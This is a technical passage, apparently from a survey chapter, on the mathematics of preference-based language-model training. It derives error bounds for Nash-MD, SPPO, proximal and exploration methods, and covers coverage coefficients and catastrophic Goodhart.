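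This substitute can miss a bias that affects an estimate and its target in the same way. It also has no direct counterpart when a whole response is one action, because there is no next state to provide a target. To adjust the penalty in preference training, a developer would need another measure, such as the preference model's error on new human comparisons of the current policy's responses.

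## Approximate best responses in preference games

A policy that learns a preference game by self-play is its own opponent, so its objective changes with every update. Even an exact update can move the policy away from the Nash policy, as in the rock-paper-scissors example with no fixed reference. Errors in the preferences add a second difficulty. In the simplest case, the developer trains one preference model and uses it in every round, so the error stays the same.

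### A fixed error in the preference table

Suppose the preference model P̂ is within ε of the true probability P for every pair of responses. Let π̂ be the Nash policy of the game that uses P̂, and let μ be any opponent. Then

- P(π̂ ≻ μ) ≥ P̂(π̂ ≻ μ) − ε, because an average of entries is off by no more than the worst entry;
- P̂(π̂ ≻ μ) ≥ ½, because no policy beats π̂ in the wrong game;
- P(π̂ ≻ μ) ≥ ½ − ε, from the two lines together.

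So the true exploitability is at most ε. If the algorithm solves the wrong game only approximately, with exploitability δ, the second line becomes ½ − δ and the bound becomes ε + δ. The bound also holds for the regularised game, because the KL penalties are the same in both games. The bound does not depend on the number of rounds.

With a learned reward, the corresponding bound was 2ε. The bound for the game is half as large because the game's value is known to be exactly ½. That value requires P̂(y ≻ y′) and P̂(y′ ≻ y) to add up to one, which they don't for a judge that favours whichever response comes first. Averaging the judge's estimates over both orders makes them add up to one without increasing the largest error.

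The Bradley–Terry fit to the cyclic sky preferences attains the bound. It predicts ½ for every pair, an error of 1/6, so every policy is a Nash policy of the fitted game. One such policy always produces A, and its true exploitability is also 1/6. At the other extreme, random label flips change the entries of the preference matrix but not the Nash policy.

A policy can be far from the true Nash policy even when its exploitability is small. Suppose the preference model overrates B's chance against A by 0.05, and underrates A's chance against C and C's chance against B by the same amount. The Nash policy of the game with these errors produces 26% A, 26% B and 48% C instead of a third each, but its exploitability in the true game is only 0.037.

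A KL penalty improves the bound for small errors. In the regularised game with the erroneous preferences P̂, π̂ is the best response to itself, so it is the exact solution for the reward P̂(y ≻ π̂). The correct reward against the same opponent, P(y ≻ π̂), differs by at most ε. This is the one-round problem from earlier, so π̂ falls short of the true best response by at most ε²/(2β). This shortfall is the regularised exploitability. For ε = 0.05 and β = 0.1, the bound is 0.0125 instead of 0.05.

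The penalty also limits how far the Nash policy moves. Write the Nash condition for π̂ in the wrong game and for π* in the true game, subtract one from the other, multiply by π̂ − π* and add over responses:

β [KL(π̂‖π*) + KL(π*‖π̂)] = Σ_y (π̂(y) − π*(y)) · (P̂(y ≻ π̂) − P(y ≻ π*)).

The last bracket is the sum of the model's error, P̂(y ≻ π̂) − P(y ≻ π̂), and P(y ≻ π̂) − P(y ≻ π*). The second part contributes nothing because P(y ≻ y′) and P(y′ ≻ y) add up to one for every pair of responses. The first contributes at most ε times the sum of absolute differences between the two policies. By Pinsker's inequality, the left-hand side is at least β times the square of that sum, so the sum is at most ε/β. With ε = 0.01 and β = 0.1, at most five percentage points of probability move between responses.

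This holds for every β, even when β is so small that the rounds no longer contract. If a run oscillates, the fault is therefore in the update rule, and the Nash policy that the run circles is still stable. Koriyama and Liang (2026) reach a similar conclusion by a different method in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*. They prove that the regularised Nash policy is a differentiable function of the preference table, so small errors in the table shift the policy roughly in proportion to their size.

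### Errors in no-regret play

Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO), the method of Wu and colleagues, has no fixed reference. With a penalty of strength κ towards the previous policy and an error e_t in the win rates, its exact update is

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(ĝ_t(y)/κ), where ĝ_t(y) = P(y ≻ π_t) + e_t(y).

Wu and colleagues prove that without errors, and with κ growing as √T, the exploitability of the average policy π̄ falls as 1/√T. Their theorem has no error term, but the proof extends easily. For any opponent μ, the logarithm of the update gives

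κ [KL(μ‖π_t) − KL(μ‖π_{t+1})] = E_μ[ĝ_t] − κ log E_{π_t}[exp(ĝ_t/κ)].

If the estimated win rates lie between 0 and 1, the last term is at most E_{π_t}[ĝ_t] + 1/(8κ). When we add up T rounds, the intermediate KL terms cancel, which leaves

P(μ ≻ π̄) − ½ ≤ κ KL(μ‖π_0)/T + 1/(8κ) + (1/T) Σ_t (E_{π_t}[e_t] − E_μ[e_t]).

The first two terms bound the *regret*, the average amount by which μ would have done better than the policies played. With the best choice of κ, they equal √(D/(2T)), where D = KL(μ‖π_0). The last term is the average error. It is at most 2ε, and zero-mean noise in it cancels out. If the errors come from one fixed table, each policy's estimated win rate against itself is exactly ½, so E_{π_t}[e_t] is zero and the limit is ε, as before.

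The errors do not accumulate, but the regret falls slowly. Against opponents with D = 5, the regret takes 1,000 rounds to fall below 0.05. If an opponent always gives the same 200-token answer, and the initial policy assigns each token in it a probability of ½, then D = 139 and reaching the same level takes about 28,000 rounds.

*Optimistic* mirror descent needs fewer rounds. In *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the policy first moves using the previous round's win rates as a forecast, then corrects the move with the actual ones. Policies change little between rounds, so the forecasts are nearly right and the bound for the average policy falls as 1/T. The paper gives a bound on the duality gap (twice the exploitability) of 4√D/T, where D is now the largest KL divergence of any policy from the initial one.

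That formula fails when D is large. Suppose X always beats Y, but the initial policy produces X with probability e^(−100), so D = 100. Under the theorem, κ is then 2, and the log-odds of X rise by ¼ per round. After 100 rounds, the policy still almost always produces Y and the gap is close to 1, but the formula gives 0.4. The standard argument gives a bound proportional to D/T, which still improves on 1/√T in long runs.

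Optimistic updates are more sensitive to noise than to bias. A constant bias appears in both the forecast and the correction, so it does no more harm than in SPPO. Independent noise changes the forecast error every round, which adds a term proportional to ε²/κ to the bound that does not shrink with more rounds. Removing this term requires κ to grow with √T, which slows the rate back to 1/√T.

### Searching for best responses

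*Double oracle* methods search for a best response directly. They keep a pool of strategies, solve the game restricted to that pool, and add the best response to that solution. They stop when the best response is already in the pool.

*Online Double Oracle* (Dinh, Yang and colleagues, 2021) shows that if every search comes within ε of the best response, the result is an ε-equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than ε by switching. When the method stops in a preference game, the strategy returned by the last search is already in the pool, so it wins at most half the time against the solution. No other strategy does more than ε better against the solution, so the solution's exploitability is at most ε. A poor response from an earlier round does no lasting damage, because the solution to the restricted game can give it zero weight.

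In the online version, each player runs multiplicative weights, the kind of update SPPO uses, over a growing pool of strategies. If the pool's final size is k, the average regret after T rounds is at most √(k log k/(2T)), plus ε in the long run if the best responses are approximate. With k = 10, the first term falls below 0.05 after about 4,600 rounds, regardless of how many strategies the full game has. However, Dinh and colleagues have no useful bound on k, and in the worst case the pool could include every strategy. In simulations with random games, k levelled off as the number of strategies in the full game grew, at a level that depended on how many strategies the equilibrium used.

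For language models, every member of the pool could be a separately trained policy, and the output is a mixture of them. Storing and running these policies could take a lot of memory and compute.

### From the average policy to the last one

A developer usually deploys the last policy. To deploy the average policy instead, the developer would have to store the policy from every round and pick one at random for each prompt. Low exploitability of the average policy does not ensure low exploitability of the last one. If a run on the sky example divides its rounds equally among a policy that always produces A, one that always produces B and one that always produces C, the average policy has zero exploitability, but each individual policy has an exploitability of 1/6. ONPO, the optimistic method above, returns the last policy, although its theorem covers the average.

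Averaging the network weights uses fewer computing resources, but the result differs from a mixture of policies. Munos and colleagues tried it on text summarisation, with PaLM 2 as the judge. An average with a decay rate of 0.9995 won 66% of comparisons against the final policy from the same training run, while one with a decay rate of 0.999 won 48% against the final policy from its run.

Their Nash-MD algorithm comes with a guarantee for the last policy. In each round it mixes the current policy with the fixed reference and then improves the mixture against itself:

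m_t ∝ π_t^(1−η) π_ref^η, and π_{t+1}(y) ∝ m_t(y) exp((η/β) P(y ≻ m_t)).

With exact updates, one round satisfies

KL(π*‖π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − η) KL(π*‖π_t) + 2η²/β².

The first term shrinks because the policy is pulled towards the reference, and because π* does at least as well as any opponent in the regularised game, so responses that beat m_t tend to lead towards π*. The second term arises because each update takes a finite step against an opponent that then changes. A constant η would leave an error floor of 2η/β². Munos and colleagues instead let η fall as 2/(t + 2), which gives KL(π*‖π_T) ≤ 8/(β²(T + 1)).

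The bound reaches 0.01 after 800 rounds when β = 1 and after 80,000 when β = 0.1. With β = 0.1, KL(π*‖π_ref) is at most 1/(8β²) = 12.5 from the start, so the bound is uninformative for about the first 60 rounds. Standard mirror descent, which plays against π_t instead of m_t, also has a convergence guarantee for its last policy in the regularised game, but Munos and colleagues note that its known convergence rate depends on the smallest probability in the reference policy.

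The theorem assumes correct win rates, but a similar calculation shows what an error does. For small steps, an error e adds about (η/β)(E_{π_{t+1}}[e] − E_π*[e]) to the KL divergence. By Pinsker's inequality this is at most (η/β) · ε · √(2 KL). Meanwhile the pull towards the reference removes η · KL. The two balance at

KL = 2ε²/β².

For ε = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the error floor is 0.02. Zero-mean noise has no first-order effect here, and its second-order effect fades as the steps shrink.

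In the summarisation experiment, Munos and colleagues also compared policies trained against different opponents. The policy trained against a mixture with a 12.5% weight on the reference beat the policy trained by pure self-play 59% of the time and beat the policy trained only against the reference 84% of the time.

### Self-play with a neural network

Nash-MD assumes that an update can set the probability of every response freely. In a neural network, these probabilities depend on shared parameters θ, so an update changes all of them at once. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) analyses this case for *self-play policy gradient*. In each round, the algorithm samples pairs of responses from the current policy, obtains one comparison per pair, and takes one gradient step to improve the policy's regularised result against its current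 self. Apart from clipping and a constant factor, its gradients match those of online IPO, which repeats IPO on fresh pairs from the current policy.

The theorem uses three constants. G limits how much the policy's probabilities change when θ changes, and L limits how quickly the gradient changes. The third, m, guarantees a useful gradient while the policy is still exploitable:

‖gradient‖² + ε_PL ≥ 2m · exploitability.

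The term ε_PL allows for a network that cannot represent the best response. Exploitability here refers to the regularised game. If

βm ≥ G²,

then with exact gradients, each round multiplies exploitability by at most 1 − m/(4L), down to an error floor proportional to ε_PL/m. For L/m = 100, exploitability halves in about 280 rounds.

The condition is very demanding. For one class of parametrisations, the constants in the proofs turn it into β ≥ √2 · M²/F, where M is the largest possible gradient of a log-probability and F is the smallest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each direction in parameter space affects the policy. F cannot exceed M², so β must be at least √2. With β = √2, training can change the log-odds of two responses by at most 1/β ≈ 0.71. Tiapkin and colleagues train language models with β between 0.001 and 0.1, where the theorem does not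 apply. They leave open whether the condition is necessary for self-play or only for their proof, and point out that a similar algorithm does not need it when the policy's probabilities can be chosen freely.

### Why batches have to grow

With sampled gradients, the theorem also requires more comparisons in each successive round. Exploitability is the gap between the policy's result against itself and the result of its best response. After an update, the opponent has changed, and so has the best response. Tiapkin and colleagues bound the resulting extra term by

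½ ‖π_{t+1} − π_t‖₁ · ‖ν_{t+1} − π_{t+1}‖₁,

where ν_{t+1} is the new best response and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute differences. The first factor is at most G times the learning rate γ times the length of the sampled gradient. The second is at most √(2S/β), where S is the exploitability.

In ordinary gradient descent, noise in the gradient cancels to first order because it has no preferred direction, and a smaller learning rate removes the rest. The extra term depends on the length of the noise, which does not cancel. Suppose a batch of B pairs gives gradient noise with variance σ²/B. Ignoring higher-order terms, the gradient step lowers √S by γm√S, while the moving best response can raise it by γGσ/√(8βB). These balance at

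S = G²σ²/(8βm²B).

The learning rate has dropped out, so in this bound only a larger batch lowers the floor.

The theorem therefore allows the batch size to grow in proportion to the number of rounds. With a single prompt and one parameter per response, the number of comparisons grows roughly as 1/S², so reducing exploitability from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about 100 times as many. With many prompts, the number in the general guarantee grows as 1/S⁴, so the same reduction takes 10,000 times as many, though stronger assumptions about the reference policy restore the 1/S² rate. The noise may do less harm in practice than in this worst case.

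### Proximal steps

To avoid the condition on β, Tiapkin and colleagues embed self-play in the *proximal point* method. Each proximal round solves a complete game in which both players also pay a penalty of β/η for moving away from the previous policy π_k. The exact solution satisfies

log π_{k+1}(y) = α log π_k(y) + (1 − α) log π_ref(y) + P(y ≻ π_{k+1})/κ + constant,

with α = 1/(1 + η) and κ = β(1 + 1/η). This is the two-penalty recursion from earlier with one change: the win rates are against the new policy instead of the old one.

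That change removes the oscillation. In the 70–30 rock-paper-scissors example, preferences push the policy around the Nash policy instead of towards it. A step based on the policy before the update moves it farther from the Nash policy, while a step based on the policy after the update moves it closer. *Extragradient* methods approximate the second kind by taking a trial step, then going back and repeating the step with win rates against the trial policy. The table shows the factor by which each method multiplies a small deviation from the Nash policy in one round.

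| Update | β = 0.05, η = 0.1 | β = 0.05, η = 1 | No fixed reference, κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rates against the old policy | 0.93 | 1.26 | 1.007 |
| Extragradient | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.993 |
| Proximal point | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.993 |

The proximal factor is below one for any step size. Small steps barely change the policy, which is why they also stabilise ordinary mirror descent with a fixed reference.

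In practice the algorithm solves each proximal game only approximately. For an exact solution, the quantity

P(y ≻ π_{k+1}) − β log(π_{k+1}(y)/π_ref(y)) − (β/η) log(π_{k+1}(y)/π_k(y))

is the same for every response. The *residual* is its largest deviation from a constant, and ε_PP is a bound on the squared residual, averaged over prompts. Tiapkin and colleagues prove that

KL(π*‖π_k) ≤ (1 + η/2)^(−k) KL(π*‖π_0) + 2ε_PP/β².

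The floor follows from one inequality in their proof. Write A_k for √KL(π*‖π_k). Because π* does at least as well as the new policy in the regularised game, the preference terms can only help, and

β(1 + 1/η) A²_{k+1} ≤ (β/η) A²_k + √(2ε_PP) A_{k+1}.

Once the distance stops changing, this leaves βA² ≤ √(2ε_PP) A, which gives A² ≤ 2ε_PP/β².

Since ε_PP is a squared residual, a value of 0.01 means that win rates may be off by 0.1, and at β = 0.1 the floor is then 2. If the win rates are off by at most ε = 0.01 and the algorithm solves the resulting game exactly, ε_PP is at most 0.0001 and the floor at the same β is 0.02. This floor is 2ε²/β², the same as for Nash-MD with shrinking steps.

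The effect of optimisation errors depends on the step size. If the new log-probabilities differ by δ from those of the policy's own best response in the proximal game, the residual is κδ, so the floor becomes 2(1 + 1/η)²δ². The table uses β = 0.1 and δ = 0.01.

| η | Extra penalty β/η | Proximal rounds to cut KL to 1% | Floor from δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 12 | 0.0008 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 95 | 0.024 |
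| 0.01 | 10 | 924 | 2.0 |

Large steps look better in both columns, but they make each game harder to solve, so δ is likely to be larger.

The corresponding guarantee for exploitability is much weaker. At β = η = 0.1, its floor is about 3,000 times ε_PP, or 0.3 for ε = 0.01. If the error comes from one fixed table, the earlier argument limits the exploitability of the exact solution to 0.0005. The bound of 0.3 also covers errors that change from round to round, but most of the difference probably comes from the successive inequalities in the proof.

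### The cost of removing the condition

Self-play policy gradient can solve each proximal game because κ replaces β in the stability condition, and a small enough η makes κ as large as necessary. Tiapkin and colleagues prove that the combined method reaches any chosen accuracy for every β up to 1, apart from the network's approximation error. The number of comparisons required grows with accuracy at the same rate as before.

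The constants in the proof make the guaranteed convergence very slow. For the class of parametrisations above, the proof sets η = βF/(√2M² − βF). With M = 1, F = 0.1 and β = 0.1, η is 0.007, and halving the bound on the KL divergence takes 195 proximal rounds, each with many rounds of self-play. With one parameter per response, the constants are exponential in 1/β. For three equally likely responses and β = 0.1, the proof would need a step size of the order of 10^(−15). The theorem therefore establishes that the last policy converges, but not how long training should take.

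### Extragradient and COMAL

Extragradient methods need only two steps per round, but they are sensitive to noise. In EGPO, the policy-gradient version, the noise term in the guarantee is the gradient variance divided by β², which is 10,000 times the variance at β = 0.01. Tiapkin and colleagues observe that the analysis implicitly needs growing batches too. EGPO also requires samples drawn uniformly from all possible responses, and for a language model almost all of these would be gibberish.

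COMAL, another method they discuss, targets the game without a KL penalty. It repeatedly solves a regularised game and then makes the solution the new reference. This is the proximal method without a fixed reference, and its existing guarantee is that the policies converge eventually, with no rate. Setting the fixed penalty to zero in the inequality above shows what errors can do:

A_{k+1} ≤ A_k + √(2ε_PP)/κ.

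This bound does not discount old errors. With κ = 1 and win rates off by 0.01, A can grow by 0.014 per round, so after 100 rounds the bound allows a KL divergence of 2 even if training started at the Nash policy. The bound stays finite over an unlimited run only if the residuals shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. A win-rate table with fixed errors does less harm to exploitability, because the method then approaches a Nash policy of the wrong game, which is exploitable by at most ε in the true game.

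### Experiments with the proximal method

The practical version, *Nash Prox*, keeps a slowly moving average of the network's weights and penalises distance from both that average and the fixed reference, instead of solving each game separately. Tiapkin and colleagues set the strength of the penalty for distance from the average to ten times β, which corresponds to η = 0.1.

The first test of Nash Prox used synthetic games with 100 responses and β = 0.01. Three random matrices determined the preferences, two fixed for the whole experiment and one drawn for each prompt. No Bradley–Terry model could represent these preferences. A small network had to learn a policy for all prompts. Over 25 random seeds, Nash Prox reached lower exploitability than online IPO, EGPO and Nash-MD, while online DPO diverged. Every baseline's exploitability sometimes rose during training.

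Tiapkin and colleagues regard these rises as direct evidence that self-play needs the condition on β. The results are consistent with that, but exploitability can also rise in a run that later converges. In a separate test on rock-paper-scissors, again with β = 0.01, EGPO and Nash Prox were steadier than online IPO. EGPO did better at first and Nash Prox later, but exploitability rose at times for all three.

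In the language-model experiment, Gemma-3-4B was fine-tuned and then trained for one pass over about 80,000 prompts, or roughly 2,500 updates. A 2-billion-parameter preference model compared the responses during training, and a separate 27-billion-parameter model judged the final policies. The table gives the share of comparisons that the policy in each row won.

| | Fine-tuned start | Online DPO | Online IPO |
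|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 93.3% | – | 52.8% |
| Online IPO | 93.6% | 47.2% | – |
| Nash Prox | 94.3% | 53.4% | 56.3% |

The 99.9% confidence intervals for comparisons between trained policies are ±1.7 percentage points, so Nash Prox's lead is statistically clear but small. The researchers ran the judge on each pair in both orders and dropped the roughly 40% of cases where the result depended on the order. Counting those cases as ties would reduce the lead over online DPO to about 52% against 48%. The researchers also used the same judge to choose each method's settings, and Nash Prox had one more setting to tune.

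Online DPO diverged in the synthetic games but beat online IPO in this experiment. The opposite result would have been more likely if cyclic preferences had been a major obstacle. The extra penalty may have helped mainly by slowing changes in the policy. Tiapkin and colleagues left out Nash-MD and EGPO, whose current implementations would have needed around 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration, so the experiment does not compare the different ways of stabilising a game.

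### How cyclic preferences affect convergence

The bounds above treat all preferences as if they could be entirely cyclic. Koriyama and Liang measure how cyclic a preference table is by finding the scores f for which f(y) − f(y′) best fits the table of P(y ≻ y′) − ½. The *cyclic part* c is the largest remaining error. For the sky example with Bradley–Terry scores of 1, 2 and 0, c is 0.027, while the largest entry in the table is 0.38. For the cyclic version, c equals the largest entry, 1/6.

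In one exact algorithm, an opponent first plays its best response to the current policy, and the policy then takes a penalised step against that opponent. For any η up to (β/c)², each round divides the bound on KL(π*‖π_t) by 1 + η. At β = 0.1, cutting the bound to 1% of its initial value takes two rounds with the Bradley–Terry preferences and 15 with the cyclic ones. Earlier guarantees depend on the largest entry instead of c. Substituting that entry, 0.38, for c in the same formula would give 70 rounds for the Bradley–Terry case.

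If β is greater than c, the algorithm converges even without a penalty towards the previous policy. The same idea strengthens the earlier contraction bound for repeated IPO, which required β > λm, where λ is the on-policy share and m is the largest distance of any preference from ½. Moving probability from some responses to others changes the score-like part of every win rate by the same amount, and normalisation removes it. Only the cyclic part feeds back, so c can replace m, and the accumulated error has a span of at most

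span(e)/(β − λc).

With on-policy samples, β = 0.1 and the Bradley–Terry scores above, the limit is 14 times the span of the per-round error. The old condition would have required β to exceed 0.38.

Koriyama and Liang also examine what each round contributes when c is small compared with β. They start from the reference policy and take full best-response steps, with no penalty for moving away from the previous policy. To first order, the first round gives the reward-based solution, where the reward is the average win rate against the reference policy. The second round adds the whole first-order correction for cycles, and later rounds make only smaller changes. A simulation with 20 responses agreed closely with this approximation.

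In that regime, further rounds against the same preference model bring little improvement and are useful mainly for collecting new comparisons. Whether language-model training is in that regime depends as much on β as on the preferences. A cyclic part of 0.027 is small compared with β = 0.1, but it is almost three times as large as β = 0.01, a common choice in the experiments above.

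## Errors that are small only where data were collected

Most of the bounds so far limit the error for every response or every pair, but training controls only the average error over the responses that people compared. A response that rarely appears among them adds almost nothing to that average, however wrong its score, and the next policy update may make it common.

### A rare response

Suppose the reference policy produces X 99% of the time and Y 1%. The true rewards are 0.5 for X and 0 for Y. The reward model scores X correctly but gives Y a score of 1. Under the reference policy, its mean squared error is only 0.01, a root-mean-square error of 0.1. An exact update with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of Y by e^5, or about 148, which raises Y's share to 60%. Under the new policy, the mean squared error is 0.60, and the true reward has fallen from 0.495 to 0.20. The policy falls 0.51 short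 of the optimum of J. If the error had been at most 0.1 for each response, the earlier one-round bound would have limited this shortfall to 0.05.

Write μ for the policy that supplied the compared responses and Δ for the error in the scores, after fixing the arbitrary constant. Multiplying and dividing by μ gives

E_π[Δ²] = E_μ[(π/μ)Δ²] ≤ max(π/μ) · E_μ[Δ²].

The ratio π(y)/μ(y) is the *density ratio*. Its maximum in the example is 60, and the bound holds with equality. For the average error, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

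|E_π[Δ]| ≤ √(C_π · E_μ[Δ²]), where C_π = E_π[π(y)/μ(y)].

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) use C_π as their *coverage coefficient* in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. Here C_π is 36, which limits the average error to 0.601, and the actual average error is 0.600.

For language models these ratios are very large because a response consists of many tokens. If training makes each token of a 200-token answer 13% more likely, the whole answer becomes about e^25 (70 billion) times as likely. Ye and colleagues cite an RLHF run at Anthropic in which the average ratio exceeded e^25. With C_π = e^25, an average error below 0.1 would require a mean squared error of about 10^(−13) on the sampled responses. The ratios can be even larger when the data come from another model. Ye and colleagues measured an average KL divergence of 456 between two chat models, Gemma-7B-it and Gemma-2B-it, and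 C_π is at least exp(KL(π‖μ)).

These are worst cases, in which the error sits exactly on the responses that the policy comes to favour. A preference model also generalises. If it scores responses by length alone, common responses of different lengths tell it how to score rare ones too. Ye and colleagues therefore define coverage through the errors that the model class allows. Their coefficient C compares a candidate model's squared disagreement with the fitted model on the policies of interest with its average squared disagreement on the data. Their offline algorithm is *pessimistic*: it keeps every preference model that fits the data nearly as well as the best one, and judges each policy by the worst of them. With n comparisons and |𝒫| candidate models, its regularised exploitability is at most

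4√(2 log(|𝒫|/δ) · C/n)

with probability 1 − δ. Ye and colleagues expect C to explode for realistic language models, which is their reason for collecting new data during training.

### Games need more coverage

With a true reward, a pessimistic method can compete with any policy that the data cover well. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can do this for general preferences, because a policy's exploitability also depends on opponents that the data may not cover.

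A small example makes the difficulty concrete. The data contain only X and Y, which tie. A third response, Z, never appears. Three preference tables fit the data equally well:

| Possible truth | X beats Z | Y beats Z | Nash policy within the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 1/2 | 0 | always X |
| Game 2 | 0 | 1/2 | always Y |
| Game 3 | 1 | 1 | always X or always Y |

The data cover a Nash policy in each game, but they do not identify the true game, and more comparisons of X and Y would not identify it either. A policy that produces Y with probability p has exploitability at least p/2 in game 1, because Z beats Y. The same bound holds for X in game 2 and for Z in game 3. Every policy must give at least one of the three responses a probability of at least 1/3, so its exploitability is at least 1/6 in at least one of the games.

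### What a KL limit buys

The KL penalty keeps the policy near the data, and the *Donsker–Varadhan inequality* states how much protection this gives. It follows from the closed form for the KL-regularised objective, with the error Δ in place of the reward and μ as the reference policy. For every b > 0,

E_π[Δ] ≤ b · KL(π‖μ) + b log E_μ[exp(Δ/b)].

If Δ is normally distributed under μ with mean zero and standard deviation s, the last term is s²/(2b), and the best choice of b gives

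E_π[Δ] ≤ s√(2 KL(π‖μ)).

For s = 0.1 and a KL divergence of 10, the average error is at most 0.45. The coverage coefficient is at least e^10, so the Cauchy–Schwarz bound is at least 15.

The improvement comes from assuming more about the error than its mean square. In the example with X and Y, the new policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is 2.1. A normally distributed error with the same mean square would average at most about 0.2 under the new policy, but the actual error averages 0.6 because all of it is on one rare response.

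*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies the case where large errors are even more common. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx). With heavy-tailed errors, the last term of the inequality is infinite for every b, so the KL limit guarantees nothing. The paper proves that policies can then achieve arbitrarily high average scores with arbitrarily small KL divergence.

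Their construction makes one extreme event slightly more likely. If Δ exceeds x with probability x^(−3), it exceeds 10,000 with probability 10^(−12). Raising that probability to 0.1% adds at least 10 to the average score and requires a KL divergence of only 0.02. With a threshold of a million and a probability of 0.001%, the gain is the same and the KL divergence is smaller. With an exponential tail, e^(−x), the first change would require a KL divergence of about 10. The new policy behaves like the old one 99.9% of the time, so its true quality hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

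By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then true quality grows without bound as β goes to zero. They doubt that independence holds in practice.

They also tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat, the larger model's scores were approximately normal. On 30,000 random token sequences, the smaller model's scores were also approximately normal, but the larger model's could have had either a light or a heavy tail. A search for token sequences with extreme scores found none worth exploiting, since using the best one 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13. A light-tailed score suggests a light-tailed error but does not prove it.

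A bounded reward rules out this failure. Methods such as IPO and Nash-MD use win rates, which always lie between 0 and 1, so their errors cannot be infinite. They can still fail as in the first example, where no error exceeded 1.

### Penalising poor coverage directly

Huang and colleagues replace the KL penalty with one based on the *chi-squared divergence*, E_μ[(π/μ − 1)²], which equals C_π − 1. The penalty thus measures the coverage coefficient itself. Let m be the mean squared error under μ. Since √(C_π m) is at most (bC_π + m/b)/2 for any b > 0,

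E_π[r] ≥ E_π[r̂] − (b/2)C_π − m/(2b).

The last term is the same for all policies, so maximising the other two also maximises a lower bound on the true reward. Applying the error bound once to the resulting policy π and once to any comparison policy π′ gives

E_π′[r] − E_π[r] ≤ bC_π′ + m/b,

which is 2√(C_π′ m) for the best b. The trained policy's own coverage has dropped out, because the penalty has already paid for it.

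With b = 0.1, the first example ends with Y at 6% instead of 60%, and the true reward is 0.47 instead of 0.20. But the same penalty would hold Y at 6% even if its score of 1 were correct.

The practical method, *χPO*, combines the chi-squared and KL penalties and needs only a one-line change to DPO. DPO treats the reward as β log z plus a constant, where z is the ratio π/π_ref. Mixing the two penalties equally replaces β log z with β(z + log z). If a response's reward is 25β above the constant, DPO makes the response e^25 times as likely as it was under π_ref, while the mixed penalty makes it 22 times as likely. For general preferences, Huang and colleagues analyse a self-play version, which still needs the data to cover some opponents.

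### Many small moves

A fixed reference limits density ratios for the whole of training. The earlier limit of 1/β on changes in log-odds, for rewards or win rates between 0 and 1, implies the bound that Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, use for the regularised optimum:

e^(−1/β) ≤ π(y)/π_ref(y) ≤ e^(1/β).

At β = 0.1 the upper limit is 22,026.

If the reference is reset to the latest policy each round, the limit applies to each round separately. With a penalty of strength κ, T rounds can multiply a response's probability by up to e^(T/κ). For example, if κ = 1 and the preference model wrongly scores one response 1 and all others 0, that response's odds grow by a factor of e per round. If its initial probability is e^(−25), the policy produces it half the time after 25 rounds, even though the KL divergence between successive policies never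 exceeds 0.125. With a fixed reference and β = 0.1, its probability could never exceed e^(−15), about 3 in 10 million.

Fresh comparisons can stop this. If the developer samples 10,000 responses per round, the overrated response should first appear after about 16 rounds, when its share is around 0.01%. Labellers then have nine rounds to correct its score before it reaches 50%. More generally, each update multiplies the probability of any response by at most e^(1/κ), so a mean squared error that is small on fresh samples stays fairly small after the next update.

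Preference model errors are harder to correct when they underrate responses than when they overrate them. In the identity from the first section, the signal error has two parts, E_π[r̂ − r] for the trained policy and E_π′[r − r̂] for the comparison policy. Labelling samples from π reduces the first part. The second can stay large if π′ favours responses that the preference model scores too low, because training moves π away from those responses and labellers never see them.

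### Deliberate exploration

Xiong et al. and Ye et al. therefore divide the sampling between two policies. The *main agent* is the best policy according to the current reward or preference model. The *enhancer* supplies the other response in each pair to make the comparisons informative.

Xiong and colleagues analyse rewards that are weighted sums of d features of a response, which in the sky example might be precision and playfulness. Suppose 1,000 past pairs differ by one unit in precision and 10 differ by one unit in playfulness. The uncertainty in each weight is then roughly proportional to 1/√1000 ≈ 0.03 for precision and 1/√10 ≈ 0.32 for playfulness. The enhancer would therefore choose responses whose playfulness differs from the main agent's. There are only d directions to learn about, so the large uncertainties soon shrink.

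Ye and colleagues extend the idea to general preferences. They measure uncertainty by the *information ratio* Γ_t, the most a candidate preference model could disagree with the fitted one on the new pair of policies, relative to their disagreement on all past data. The sum of min(1, Γ_t²) over the rounds is at most d, the *eluder coefficient*. After T ≥ 2d rounds the average of these terms is at most ½, so Γ_t is at most 0.71 in at least one round. In that round, a small error on past data guarantees a small error on the new pair. The enhancer has already chosen the most uncertain opponent, so the guarantee covers every other opponent too.

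For an exploitability of ε, the theorem uses

18T log(2T|𝒫|/δ)/ε²

comparisons per round. With T = 20, ε = 0.1 and a logarithm of 20, that is 720,000 per round. The guarantee applies to the policy from some round, not necessarily the last, so the developer has to pick it out with a validation set. The algorithm also needs an exact solver for the regularised game and a search over all policies for the most uncertain opponent.

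In practice, Ye and colleagues' enhancer samples n responses from the main agent and picks the best. This makes a response at most n times as likely as it is under the main agent. With n = 4, a response of probability e^(−25) would still almost never be sampled.

For Bradley–Terry preferences, *exploratory preference optimisation* (XPO), by Xie and colleagues, avoids the search. As *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* describes it, XPO compares a response from π_t with one from π_ref and adds a term to the DPO loss that lowers the new policy's log-probability on the reference responses. Substituting DPO's implied reward r̂ explains the effect:

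β E_ref[log(π/π_ref)] = E_ref[r̂] − β log Z.

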